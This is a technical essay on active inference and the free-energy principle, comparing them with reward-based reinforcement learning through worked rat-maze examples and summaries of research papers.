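- The second takes its probabilities from the image itself, finds nothing odd about a blob and does nothing.
- The third finds untextured colour improbable. It wanders the stadium until it comes across a tartan flag in a back room.
- The fourth knows about football and the world in general. It recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

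Any behaviour could count as surprise reduction for some robot of this kind. Friston answers that natural selection (or a designer) would select among the robots, because only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark objects that many species share a wood, each adapted to it in its own way, and it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be the optimal inhabitant. One also has to specify what job an animal does and over what period to average its surprise.

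Friston largely accepts the criticism that his principle is tautological. He compares it to adaptive fitness, where animals are here because they are fit and count as fit because they are here. But he insists that the free-energy bound adds something, because it implies that anything that keeps its surprise low must infer the causes of its sensations. Thornton doesn't see how a particular way of bounding surprise could help anything live longer.

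Thornton's objection seems right about the general principle but weaker against particular models. Once a theorist has specified that a rat predicts a hydration of 100 with a certain precision, the model implies how hard the rat should work for water at each level of dehydration, which can be tested against what the rat does. The objection is stronger when the theorist chooses the prediction after watching the rat. Reward theorists have the same freedom, since they can find a reward to fit any rule a rat might follow, so a fair comparison has to count the assumptions that both sides make.

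### Optimistic predictions

Sun and Firestone (2020) restarted the argument in *The Dark Room Problem*, where they wrote that an agent could "hack" the minimisation of prediction error by going somewhere nothing happens. They worried that the standard reply is trivial, because it seems to amount only to the claim that animals leave dark, foodless corners because they predict that they won't stay there.

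Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that an animal's model is biased towards favourable states, so it keeps predicting adequate blood sugar even throughout a famine. This prediction, an optimistic prior, is false while the animal is hungry, but it leads the animal to look for food, which may make the prediction true.

Proponents cite the placebo effect as evidence that confident expectations can drive action. People who expect a treatment to relieve their pain often do feel less of it, and the effect extends as far down as the spinal cord. When experimenters change how confident people are, the size of the effect changes too. These findings are good evidence that expectations alter the body, but weaker evidence that expectations can replace desires, because the patients presumably also wanted the pain to stop.

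According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, some optimistic priors are innate, including those that regulate the body. Animals acquire others by repeating an action until it becomes a habit, and people learn them from parents and peers. An agent also takes up a goal more readily when it is reducing its errors faster than expected. Goals can also fade. A child who thinks she is brilliant at maths may revise that prediction after enough bad marks, and her former goal becomes an ordinary belief about her ability.

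This is more informative than saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable, the kind of explanation Van de Cruys and colleagues object to. They also claim that their account is testable, because once one specifies the organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else has to follow from minimising prediction error over the long term. But the initial expectations include the states the organism ought to be in. A reward theorist who lists water, food and warmth as innate rewards makes much the same assumption, and also has a theory of how animals acquire further goals from them.

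Another drawback of optimistic priors is that they make the model systematically wrong about the animal's condition. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, don't consider this a problem. They attribute the whole dark room paradox to the assumption that agents need accurate models of the world.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describe the reply as a bias towards predicting things like full bellies and adequate hydration. But Byrnes's point that one can expect something without wanting it applies here too. A rat that has learned that a tone precedes a shock confidently expects the shock, yet it tries to get away. High confidence therefore isn't enough to make an animal bring about what it predicts.

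Van de Cruys and colleagues have part of an answer. Predictions about the position and movement of the body have a special connection to the muscles, so a rat can expect a shock without walking towards it, as long as it doesn't predict the movements of walking there. The researchers propose that the rat predicts some movements and not others because its brain assumes that the desired outcome has happened and infers which behaviour would have produced it. This calculation may well use only probabilities, but something still has to select water rather than the shock as the outcome to assume.

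(A second reply to Sun and Firestone, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, relies on the errors an agent expects in the long run, which give it a reason to explore.)

### Knowing where the pizza is

Schwarz thinks the simple version of the theory is "clearly nuts". He reaches for a slice of pizza because he knows he isn't eating it and would like to be, not because he believes he already is.

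He has two objections. If false predictions of eating pizza cause him to reach for it, something must explain why his false predictions are mostly of pleasant and useful things, which would otherwise be a miraculous coincidence. Evolution plausibly explains basic predictions about the body, but it is less helpful with a craving for pizza, which seems to need some process that works out new goals from old ones.

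The second objection is that an agent needs to track both the actual state and the goal. To pick up the slice, Schwarz has to know where his arm is, where the plate is and what is in the way. If his model of the world wrongly puts the pizza in his mouth, it is hard to see how he could take it from the plate. The rat with the firm prediction has a mild version of this problem, since it estimates its hydration at 98 when its senses indicate 80. It can still drink the right amount, because it needs only one number, the gap between estimate and sensation, to work out how much water it is missing. Reaching across a crowded table takes much more information.

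The 2009 car suggests a way around the problem. Its sensors were accurate, so it had an accurate estimate of where it was, and only its predictions about how it would move from there were optimistic. At the bottom of the valley, it correctly estimated that it was at the bottom but predicted that it was about to accelerate. In the same way, Schwarz could have accurate beliefs about his arm and the plate, and a false prediction only about what his arm will do next.

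This works, but the agent then needs a prediction of how it will move from every situation it might be in. The car had learned such a set of predictions, which is effectively a policy. If someone moved the target, the car would keep driving to the old location until it was retrained. By contrast, the reward theorists' model-based rat needs to change only its belief about where the water is.

Clark answers such worries differently in *Beyond desire?* (2019), where he argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which can bring about action. As Junker and colleagues explain his view, the relevant predictions are counterfactual, meaning they are about what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way. Schwarz can know that the pizza is on the plate and also predict that, if he reached for it, he would soon be tasting it. The two predictions don't conflict, so the second doesn't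 have to make his model of the actual state any less accurate.

But people make counterfactual predictions about many things they have no wish to do. Schwarz can be just as sure that he would burn his hand if he put it in the pizza oven. Clark says that a prediction's motivating force depends on its precision relative to other predictions. If precision means how certain the outcome is, the burn should motivate Schwarz as much as the pizza. To produce the right behaviour, precision has to be higher for outcomes that are good for the agent, which gives it the role that value has in other theories.

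Schwarz suggests a repair in which the agent has one probability distribution for what it believes and another for what it is aiming at, and chooses acts that bring the first closer to the second. He finds this much more plausible and much less revolutionary. Perception and action would then minimise different free energies, and the goal would again be separate from the beliefs. Later versions of active inference do have a separate distribution for preferences.

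### When the water turns foul

In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argues that the proposed solutions to the dark-room problem either don't fit the evidence or demand too much computation. His later objection about contaminated water illustrates the computational difficulty. He argues that one prediction can't easily be both firm and open to correction.

One could write the exception into the prediction: "unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink water". As Junker and colleagues set out the argument, this needs a rule for when the agent may revise the prediction. The rule can't be ordinary Bayesian updating, which would also treat a long thirst as evidence against the prediction. So the prediction has to come with a list of the circumstances in which evidence can change it. The list would be enormous even for a simple animal, which would have to be born with most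 of it. An agent with separate desires doesn't need the list, because only the desire has to change.

Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that a prediction can behave like a belief or a goal, depending on how confident the agent is that its own actions can bring about the predicted state. The agent's model also includes expectations about when to correct an error by acting and when to correct it by changing its mind. An animal can therefore learn when to update, and doesn't need a complete list of those cases at birth.

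Their reply is more convincing if the rat has predictions at more than one level. "I will be well hydrated" and "my stomach will be settled" can be innate and nearly fixed, while "I will drink at the left spout" is learned and can be given up. When the water turns foul, the rat learns that drinking there upsets its stomach, so it drops the prediction about the spout and keeps the two basic ones. It doesn't need a special exception for contamination or for anything else that might go wrong with a spout. But it does need to be able to plan, because it has to work out which actions will satisfy the basic predictions.

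Thirst is harder to explain by confidence in success. The child gives up on maths as she gathers evidence that she isn't good at it. A rat that has searched all day without finding water has similar evidence that its actions won't work, but it stays thirsty. Van de Cruys and colleagues can say that the precision of such predictions is innate and doesn't depend on success. They also discuss hunger strikers, whose political or social expectations temporarily have higher precision than their predictions about their bodies. Here the precision has changed because something else has come to matter more, not because the strikers have evidence that the body can do without food.

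## Inference that carries its own preferences

Schwarz's fix was to give an agent one probability distribution for its beliefs and another for its goals. Active inference had taken much this form by 2015, when Friston, Francesco Rigoli and four co-authors published *Active Inference and Epistemic Value*. Their agent works out what each plan would probably lead to and compares that with a separate preference distribution, so it doesn't have to predict that it has already drunk. It also gives each plan credit for anything it would learn along the way. The resulting score is the plan's expected free energy, and lower is better.

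Expected free energy is a different quantity from variational free energy, despite the similar name. Junker and colleagues explain that an agent minimises variational free energy to make sense of observations it already has, and uses expected free energy to choose between actions whose results it hasn't seen yet.

### What a plan costs

A plan here is a fixed sequence of actions, such as walking to the junction and turning left. To score it, the agent uses its beliefs about how actions change the hidden state of the world and how probable each observation is in each state. Together these give Q(o | plan), the probability of each observation o if the agent follows the plan. The preference distribution, P*, gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. The expected free energy is

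G(plan) = KL(Q(o | plan) ‖ P*(o)) + E[H(P(o | s))]

The first term, the risk, is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. The second term, the ambiguity, is the entropy of the observations in a given state s, averaged over the states the plan might lead to. A full spout drips half the time, so a rat that can only listen for a drip has 0.69 nats of uncertainty about what it will hear, even if it knows the spout is full. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A rat that can taste the water faces no ambiguity.

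Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, also writes the score in a form that makes the value of information easier to see:

G(plan) = −E[ln P*(o)] − I(s; o)

The first part is the average surprise of the predicted outcomes, with surprise calculated from the agent's preferences instead of its beliefs. The second, I(s; o), is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state from its observations. Because the formula subtracts this second part, an agent will sometimes make a detour just to find something out, which looks like curiosity. If the agent is also unsure how its world works, many versions subtract a novelty term for what it expects to learn about those workings by following the plan.

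The agent chooses among plans with a softmax rule, so the probability of each plan is proportional to e^(−G).

### The rat's two turns

Let the thirsty rat's preferences be 0.9 for water and 0.1 for no water, and treat getting water or not as the hidden state. The rat can taste which state it is in, so the ambiguity is zero and only the risk remains:

Left: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044 nats

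Right: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.363 nats

The probability of turning left is e^(−0.044) / (e^(−0.044) + e^(−1.363)), or about 0.789, the same as for the reward model with β = ln 9.

Kouw's second form gives the same scores. Under the preferences, a drink has a surprise of 0.105 nats and a dry spout 2.303 nats, so the average surprise is 0.545 nats for the left arm and 1.863 nats for the right. A visit to either arm also resolves 0.500 nats of uncertainty about whether the rat gets water. Subtracting this gives 0.044 and 1.363. The information gain is the same in both arms, so it doesn't affect the choice.

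It would have an effect if the maze had a third arm where the rat always found water. The risk of that arm is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, which is more than the 0.044 for the left arm. Choosing between the two, the rat would go to the left arm, where water is less reliable, slightly more than half the time. This is because risk measures the distance from a 90% chance of water, and by this measure 80% is closer to 90% than 100% is.

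This odd result depends on what the modeller counts as a hidden state. If the hidden state is the rat's location, the rat knows its state, and its uncertainty about the water counts as ambiguity. The left arm then has an expected free energy of 0.545 nats and the certain arm still has 0.105, so the rat chooses the certain arm about 61% of the time. The beliefs about water and the preferences are the same in both versions. In the original maze, both versions predict the same choices because both arms are equally uncertain.

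### Believing one thing and wanting another

According to Junker and colleagues, this version of active inference contains desires, even if its proponents call them something else. Standard implementations store the agent's knowledge in two arrays. A holds the probability of each observation in each state, and B holds the effects of actions on states. A third array, C, holds the agent's preferences. The agent revises A and B as it gains experience, but in most implementations C stays the same.

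Junker and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. It explores, finds only blue and correctly concludes that it lives in a blue world, but it still prefers red. The agent therefore has one set of states that it changes to fit the world and another that it uses to choose actions, which is how the Humean picture distinguishes beliefs from desires.

This arrangement lets the rat know that its hydration is 80 while preferring 100, whereas the rat with the firm prediction had to estimate its hydration at 98. If the water turns foul, the rat's preferences can change to 0.1 for water and 0.9 for none. The two risks then swap, and the probability of turning left falls to 0.211, as it did for the model-based rat. Once the rat has drunk enough, its preferences might be 0.5 and 0.5. Each turn then has a risk of 0.193 nats, so the rat has no reason to favour either.

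Proponents reply that preferences are still priors. The 2015 paper describes preferred outcomes as those that an agent, before observing anything, expects its behaviour to bring about. Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, in their textbook *Active Inference* (2022), write that the agent has an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences, and that this belief replaces value. They acknowledge that this looks strange to anyone used to reinforcement learning.

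Junker and colleagues answer that in Bayesian statistics a "belief" is any probability distribution over states, so calling preferences "beliefs" doesn't show that they behave like beliefs in the ordinary sense. To tell whether they do, one has to look at their role in the model.

The rat example supports this answer. A rat that goes left 79% of the time finds water on about 67% of its visits, and it should expect to if it knows its own habits. Its preference distribution gives water a probability of 90%. If that were a forecast, experience should correct it, but nothing in the model does. Champion, Bowman and colleagues make the same point formally in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. A generative model implies a probability for each observation, and the preferences assign a different one, so the preferences can't be part of that model. The paper calls the preferences a target distribution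 instead. The proponents are right that preferences have the mathematical form of a prior, but the rat doesn't use them to predict what will happen.

Preferences would be more like beliefs if the agent learned them in the same way. Noor Sajid and colleagues tried this in 2021 in *Exploration and Preference Satisfaction Trade-off in Reward-Free Learning*. Their agent first explores, then comes to prefer whichever outcomes it observes most often. This turns the 2009 idea that rewards are frequently visited states into a learning rule.

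Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, begins to favour it, and ends up eating it every night, regardless of how it tastes. In Sajid and colleagues' own simulations, an agent that ran into obstacles more often than it reached its goal learned to seek out obstacles. By the same rule, a rat confined to the right arm would come to prefer dry spouts.

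Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory faces a dilemma. If the agent updates its preferences and beliefs on the same evidence by the same rule, the two should converge, which makes it hard to explain how anyone can like one thing and expect another. If the agent uses a different rule for preferences, Bayesian belief updating no longer explains everything it does. The dilemma is less pressing for basic drives such as thirst, because evolution could have fixed the preference for water and the body's state could adjust its strength. But a rat that learns from one foul mouthful to avoid a spout seems to need separate ways of learning what is good and what is common.

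### Four ways to want the same square

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how much the preference distribution matters by giving agents the same task and equations but different preferences. Each simulated agent started in the top left corner of a 3×3 grid and had to reach the bottom right. It could see which square it was in, but it had to learn where each move would take it. An episode had five time steps including the start, so the agent had four moves and needed all of them, two right and two down. Only 6 of the 256 possible sequences succeed.

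The preferences differed in two ways. A hard preference put nearly all the probability on a single square, while a soft one spread it over several squares, with more on those closer to the target. Some agents had one distribution for the whole episode, centred on the final goal. Others had a separate distribution for each time step, which marked out a route. Torresan and colleagues call this goal shaping. They trained 10 agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

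| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with a target for each step | All 10 agents reached the goal in every episode from the 8th onwards |
| Soft, with a target for each step | Learned more slowly, with some failures even after the 17th episode |
| Hard, final goal only | A drop around the 50th episode, then at least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes; at the goal 14.2% of the time |
| Soft, final goal only | A sharper drop around the 50th episode, then a similar recovery; at the goal 15% of the time |

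The percentages in the last two rows appear to be shares of all time steps. An agent can be at the goal for at most one step in five, so these figures would mean the agent succeeded in about 71% and 75% of episodes.

The agents with a target for each step did better because their preferences already specified the route, but they learned less about the grid. The agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six routes, which Torresan and colleagues suggest might help them if something blocked one.

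The drop around the 50th episode happens because the agent rates plans it has rarely tried too favourably, even when they don't lead to the goal. Suppose a hard preference gives 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. The penalty for a step is 0.08 nats if the agent is certain of landing on the goal and 4.61 if it is certain of landing on a wrong square. If it has no idea where it will land, the penalty is only 1.91, because a spread-out prediction overlaps a little with the preference. An agent that knows a correct route is certain of passing through three wrong squares before it reaches the goal, so the route's total penalty is 13.9 nats. A four-step plan with an unknown outcome at every step has a total penalty of only 7.6.

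These agents also consider each plan's variational free energy, which penalises unfamiliar plans, but this only partly corrects the problem. The agents still succeeded most of the time because at each step they took the move with the most total support from all 256 plans, rather than following the most probable plan.

Torresan and colleagues consider specifying a preference distribution to be effectively the same as designing a reward function. Hard goals correspond to sparse rewards, soft goals to dense rewards, and goal shaping to giving a learner extra rewards for intermediate steps. They add that larger active inference systems often treat the reward from a standard reinforcement learning task as the observation to prefer.

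The experiment didn't include a reinforcement learner and the grid was tiny, so it doesn't show which kind of agent is better. But all four kinds of agent minimised the same free energies. The differences between them came from preferences the experimenters wrote, much as the 2009 car got its goal from a training world the experimenters had built.

### Deriving the score from inference

Expected free energy is awkward for anyone who wants a single principle. In the standard scheme, as Torresan and colleagues describe it, the agent assigns a higher prior probability to plans with lower expected free energy, then infers what it is going to do. This builds expected free energy into the prior without explaining where that quantity comes from.

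The score isn't itself a variational free energy. Kouw attributes this to its averaging over observations the agent hasn't made yet. Adding the missing term would make it a proper variational free energy, but that term exactly cancels the ambiguity, which removes the incentive to look for information.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, get round this by enlarging the model. They start with an ordinary generative model of the future and multiply it by a preference prior, which gives high probability to the states the agent wants. They then multiply it by three "epistemic priors":

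- A prior over plans favours those that leave many future states open.
- A prior over states favours those in which the agent can predict its observations.
- A prior over combinations of states and observations favours those that would teach the agent most about how its world works.

Nuijten and colleagues prove that the variational free energy of this enlarged model equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a complexity term and a constant. The complexity term measures how far the agent's final beliefs are from the original model's predictions. An agent that minimises ordinary variational free energy in the enlarged model therefore favours plans with low expected free energy.

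Only the prior over plans matters for the rat at the junction. With the preference prior alone, the two turns have penalties of 0.545 and 1.863 nats. The prior over plans subtracts the entropy of each turn's outcomes, which is 0.500 nats in both arms, leaving the earlier values of 0.044 and 1.363.

The other priors, the epistemic ones, matter when the agent has something to find out. Nuijten and colleagues simulated a T-maze in which one arm held a reward and a cue below the junction revealed which. In all 200 episodes, the agent with the epistemic priors visited the cue and chose the rewarded arm. Two agents without these priors never visited the cue. One had only the preference prior and succeeded in 48% of episodes. The other also had a correction for the wishful thinking that comes from assuming success, and it succeeded in 52%.

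In a second maze, where moves could fail by chance, the agent with epistemic priors again succeeded every time, while a standard planner that minimised expected free energy succeeded in 61% of episodes. The planner scored each fixed sequence of actions separately, so it undervalued visiting the cue first and then deciding where to go. In a third task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The epistemic priors didn't change the success rate, which was 89% both with them and with the wishful-thinking correction alone. The agent came across the key and the door as it moved about, so it had little need to look for information.

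Given the priors, the result follows by algebra, but the priors themselves are peculiar. Nuijten and colleagues say openly that they constructed them to make the free energy split up in this way. An ordinary prior describes what an agent believes before it makes an inference. These depend on the beliefs that the inference produces, so the agent has to search for a set of beliefs that fits the priors those same beliefs generate. (The search converged reliably in all three tasks.)

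The method can also handle almost any penalty. If running takes effort, for example, a modeller can include a prior that makes longer routes less probable, and the rat will then "infer" that it will take a short one. The proof therefore gives programmers a useful way to compute plans, but it is weak evidence that this particular score follows from the nature of inference.

Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, extends the approach to agents that have to learn how their own senses and actions work. This requires a fourth epistemic prior and a separate correction term in the objective that stops the agent from getting credit for acting at random. In two grid worlds, the resulting agent reached its goal in every episode.

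### Should a wish count as prior knowledge?

Kouw, writing in August 2026, disagrees with this use of priors, arguing that the outcomes one desires from an inference "should not be viewed as a priori knowledge". He instead makes the desire for information a constraint, so the agent must choose plans that it expects to yield at least a certain amount of information. A multiplier, γ, sets how much weight information needs for the agent to meet this constraint. If the agent's plans are already informative enough, γ is 0 and the agent gives information no weight. When γ is 1, the agent chooses exactly as if it were minimising expected free energy. Kouw confirmed this in a T-maze, where the two methods' probabilities for each plan differed only by rounding errors. An agent can therefore show the same behaviour without epistemic priors.

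Kouw makes his objection in a single sentence of his discussion, and his own model applies it only in part. The model still includes a "goal prior", which in his experiments assigns a probability of 0.998 to receiving a reward. If a wish for information isn't prior knowledge, it is hard to see why a wish for water would be.

His experiments also show how much preferences matter. In a grid where the cue was several steps out of the way, a standard agent that minimised expected free energy never visited it and reached the rewarding goal in 45% of 200 trials. Under its preferences, a loss was no worse than getting nothing, so it had no reason to delay a gamble. When Kouw gave the same planner preferences in which a loss was worse than waiting, it visited the cue in every trial and reached the rewarding goal in all but one.

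### Is there still one principle?

A single equation can now cover perception and planning, but researchers disagree about what the planning part should be. Champion and colleagues identify four formulations of expected free energy and ask whether all four follow from one definition. If expected free energy is defined as risk over observations plus ambiguity, as in the rat's calculation, all four follow under certain assumptions, but Champion and colleagues know of no rigorous justification for that definition. A definition that uses preferences over hidden states has a justification, but only two of the four formulations follow from it. Nuijten and colleagues' proof also uses preferences over states, so it doesn't directly justify the definition based on observations.

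The assumptions also restrict what an agent can want. For example, a rat can't prefer to hear a drip 90% of the time, because even a full spout drips only half the time. This restriction disappears when each observation reveals the state, as when the rat tastes the water.

Even with an agreed equation, the agent would need both beliefs and preferences. A rat can learn from evidence about the maze that it will find water on the left 80% of the time, but it can't learn from that evidence to give water a preference of 0.9. Junker and colleagues therefore see a choice between a theory with only beliefs, which has trouble with planning and with changes in value, and a theory that explains more but includes something like desires. The 2009 model was closer to the first, while the models with expected free energy are closer to the second. The 2026 proofs don't change this, because the modeller still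 has to supply the preference prior separately.

Some proponents defend the theory's unity on more general grounds. Friston has argued that anything that continues to exist will appear to model its surroundings and minimise free energy, and some of his followers conclude that goals and rewards don't really exist. Junker and colleagues reply that this depends on how one reads the principle. If it describes the mechanism inside an organism, the conclusion follows only if no such mechanism could contain preferences, but active inference's own planning models contain them. If it only means that one can describe any lasting system as though it minimised free energy, it applies to rocks and oil drops as well as to rats, and it fits a rat with desires as well as one without them.

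## The case that reward and inference are two descriptions of one model

In the two-armed maze, the reward model and the expected free energy model both gave the rat a 0.789 probability of going left. They matched because the preferences in the inference model, 0.9 for water and 0.1 for no water, are the rewards of 1 and 0 in another form. Some researchers conclude that the dispute is mostly about notation. That is true for this maze, but the models give different probabilities once the maze has a third arm.

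### Turning a reward into a preference

To convert a reward R into a preference distribution, a modeller multiplies the reward of each outcome by β, raises e to that power, and scales the results so that they add up to 1:

P*(o) = e^(βR(o)) / Σ e^(βR(o′))

The rat's β was ln 9, so a drink has a weight of e^(ln 9) = 9 and a dry spout has a weight of e^0 = 1. Dividing each weight by their total of 10 gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

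Taking the logarithm of the preference reverses the conversion, since ln P*(o) = βR(o) − ln 10. The ln 10 is the same for every outcome, so it can't affect a choice. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, define utility as this logarithm. On their scale a drink is worth −0.105 and a dry spout −2.303. These values differ by 2.197, or ln 9, which is β times the difference between the original rewards of 1 and 0.

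When getting water or not is the hidden state, the expected free energy of a turn becomes

G(turn) = ln 10 − βV(turn) − H(turn)

Here V is the average reward and H is the entropy of the outcome. For the left turn, G is 2.303 − 1.758 − 0.500, or 0.044 as before. The rat chooses each turn with a probability proportional to e^(−G). Both turns have the same ln 10 and entropy terms, so these cancel and the probability is proportional to e^(βV), which is the softmax rule from the reward model.

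In the reward model, β determines how consistently the rat takes the better turn, while in the inference model it determines how strongly the rat prefers water. Sweeney and colleagues also include a separate precision parameter that multiplies G when the agent chooses. A rat with milder preferences of 0.75 and 0.25 and a precision of 2 would again go left with probability 0.789. Its choices in this maze therefore can't distinguish a strong preference for water with low precision from a milder preference with higher precision.

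The conversion has limits. An outcome with a preference of exactly 0 would need a reward of minus infinity. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes and their rewards grow without limit, the exponentials of those rewards may add up to infinity, and then the reward has no matching preference distribution.

Modellers use the conversion in both directions. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* sets an agent's prior beliefs about outcomes to a softmax function of their returns. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, treat expected free energy as a negative value function. They let an agent learn its preferences by watching experts, much as reinforcement learning researchers infer a reward from behaviour.

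Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) argue in *What is value* that prior beliefs can replace the cost functions of control theory and give the same solutions. They say they want to accommodate optimal control within active inference rather than propose a rival to it. They still think the inference version explains more, because reward explanations are circular, defining optimal behaviour as whatever maximises value and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. But if a theorist invents a reward to fit an animal's behaviour and then exponentiates it, the resulting preference distribution is just as circular. Friston and colleagues reply that prior beliefs have an origin, since higher levels of a hierarchy adjust them and natural selection may do so over generations, but reward theorists can say the same about rewards.

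### Inferring the action from its success

Reinforcement learning researchers have their own way of treating choice as inference, called control as inference. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) explains that this method adds a variable to the agent's model of the world that records whether a step was "optimal". The probability that the step was optimal is e^r, where r is the reward, so the reward is the logarithm of that probability. The agent assumes that it will act optimally and infers which action it would then take.

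Because e^r has to be a probability, r can't be above 0. Shifting the rat's rewards to 0 for a drink and −ln 9 for a dry spout makes a drink certainly optimal and a dry spout optimal with probability 1/9. The left turn is then optimal with probability 0.8 + 0.2/9, or 0.822, and the right turn with probability 0.2 + 0.8/9, or 0.289. If the rat had no initial leaning either way, Bayes' theorem gives a 74% probability that it turned left.

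This is lower than 78.9% because assuming success also changes what the rat believes about the spouts. Given that it turned right and acted optimally, the probability that it found water there is 69% instead of the true 20%, so the right arm looks better than it should. The usual remedy is to make the agent keep its original beliefs about what follows each action and revise only its beliefs about which action it takes. The probability of each turn is then proportional to e raised to its average reward, and the rat again goes left with probability 78.9%.

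Millidge and colleagues warn that without the remedy, the agent tends to seek risks, because it assumes it can change how the world works to avoid bad outcomes. Suppose the rat can have half a drink for certain or toss a coin for a whole drink or nothing, and half a drink is worth half as much as a whole one. Both options have the same average reward. But the half drink is optimal with probability 1/3 and the coin toss with probability 5/9, so the rat would gamble 62.5% of the time.

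Plans with several steps need a related correction, which stops the agent from planning around lucky outcomes that its policy couldn't produce. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) takes this correction from earlier work by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. With the correction and preferences proportional to e^R, the agent maximises its expected reward.

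Control as inference and active inference are thus closely related. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from optimal control with hidden states. According to Millidge and colleagues, the two approaches differ mainly in where they encode value. Control as inference puts it in the extra variable and keeps the world model accurate. Active inference puts it in a prior over observations. Unlike standard control as inference, this gives the agent a reason to look for information. Millidge and colleagues also built a variant of active inference that puts value in the likelihood instead. When the agent can see the state of the world, this variant matches control as inference exactly.

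### When does active inference maximise reward?

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues worked out when an agent that minimises expected free energy also maximises reward. They assumed that the agent already knows how its actions change the world, and gave it preferences proportional to e^(βR).

As β grows, the preferences become more extreme. At β = ln 99, the rat's preference for water is 0.99, and as β approaches infinity, all of the preference goes to the outcomes with the highest reward. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in this limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent takes the one that leaves its future state most uncertain. When states are hidden, the agent also favours sequences that lead to informative observations, and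 the result holds only if it infers those states exactly.

The proof doesn't explain the match at 0.789, since a rat with an infinite β would always turn left. At a finite β, the models agree in the two-armed maze because the two turns happen to have equal entropies.

The method of planning matters too. In the limit of large β, the standard scheme, which scores each fixed sequence of actions separately, always maximises reward when the agent looks one step ahead, but not always when it looks further. Suppose a rat can choose between two doors. The first leads at random to a striped room with water on the left or a plain room with water on the right, and the rat can see which room it is in. The second leads to a room where the rat finds water 70% of the time whichever way it turns. The first door is better, because a rat that looks before turning always gets a drink. But "first door, then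 left" and "first door, then right" each succeed only half the time, so the standard scheme sends the rat through the second door.

A recursive scheme called sophisticated inference avoids this mistake. It works backwards from the last step, assuming that at each later step the agent will take the best action from the state it has reached. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit this is identical to backward induction, which Ernst Zermelo developed in 1913 to analyse chess. It maximises reward over any finite number of steps, again if the agent infers hidden states exactly. The practical version of the scheme generally only approximates that inference, so the reward it collects depends on how good the approximation is.

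These theorems show that active inference can maximise reward, given strong enough preferences and the right planner, but they don't show that active inference and reward maximisation are equivalent for an animal with moderate preferences.

### A third arm

The arm where the rat always finds water, which made the choice of hidden state matter, can also separate expected free energy from reward. These are the probabilities when all three arms are open and the rewards, preferences and choice rules stay the same:

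| Model | Certain arm | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.550 | 0.355 | 0.095 |
| Expected free energy, with water or no water as the hidden state | 0.426 | 0.453 | 0.121 |
| Expected free energy, with the chosen arm as the hidden state | 0.550 | 0.355 | 0.095 |

In the middle row only risk counts, and the rat again favours the less reliable left arm. This kind of model goes back to *The anatomy of choice* (2013), in which Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues proposed that agents minimise the divergence between the states they desire and those they can attain.

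The disagreement comes from the entropy H, which is 0.500 nats for the left and right arms but 0 for the certain arm. Relative to the reward model, the risk-only model multiplies the weight of each uncertain arm by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and leaves the certain arm's weight unchanged. The odds of left against right are 3.74 to 1 in all three rows, so the difference couldn't appear in the original maze. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) describes the general pattern. An agent that minimises a divergence from its preferences also maximises the entropy of its future observations, which produces its drive to seek information. Most objectives in reinforcement learning have no such entropy term.

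No other rewards for water and dry spouts can reproduce the middle row. The rat goes left more often than right, so a drink must be worth more than a dry spout. But it also goes left more often than it takes the certain arm, which would require a dry spout to be worth more than a drink. The rat's preferences violate independence, one of the conditions that Bowling and colleagues showed a goal must satisfy before a reward can express it.

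The disagreement depends on how strongly the rat prefers water. The example's preference of 0.9 is just below the threshold of about 0.924. Above that threshold, the extra water in the certain arm outweighs the entropy, and the risk-only rat also goes there most often. Da Costa and colleagues' limit is the extreme case of this.

If the hidden state is the chosen arm, the rat has no information to gain about it. Only the expected utility then remains in Sweeney and colleagues' equations, and the model matches the reward model in every arm. So whether the two theories are equivalent depends partly on what the modeller calls a state, which nobody can determine in advance from the rat's behaviour.

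Reward theorists can still reproduce the risk-only rat's behaviour if they let the reward depend on what the rat predicted. Shin and colleagues define such a reward, which for the rat is ln P*(o) minus the natural logarithm of the probability the rat gave to the outcome. A drink is then worth ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118, in the left arm and ln(0.9/1), or −0.105, in the certain arm. Inference can again be translated into reward, but the reward now partly describes the rat's beliefs, and a drink is worth more the less the rat expected it.

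### The same choices from different beliefs

Exponentiating a reward changes the form of the value but not the rat's beliefs about the maze. The rat's choices are also consistent with a more drastic change, which moves part of the value into the beliefs.

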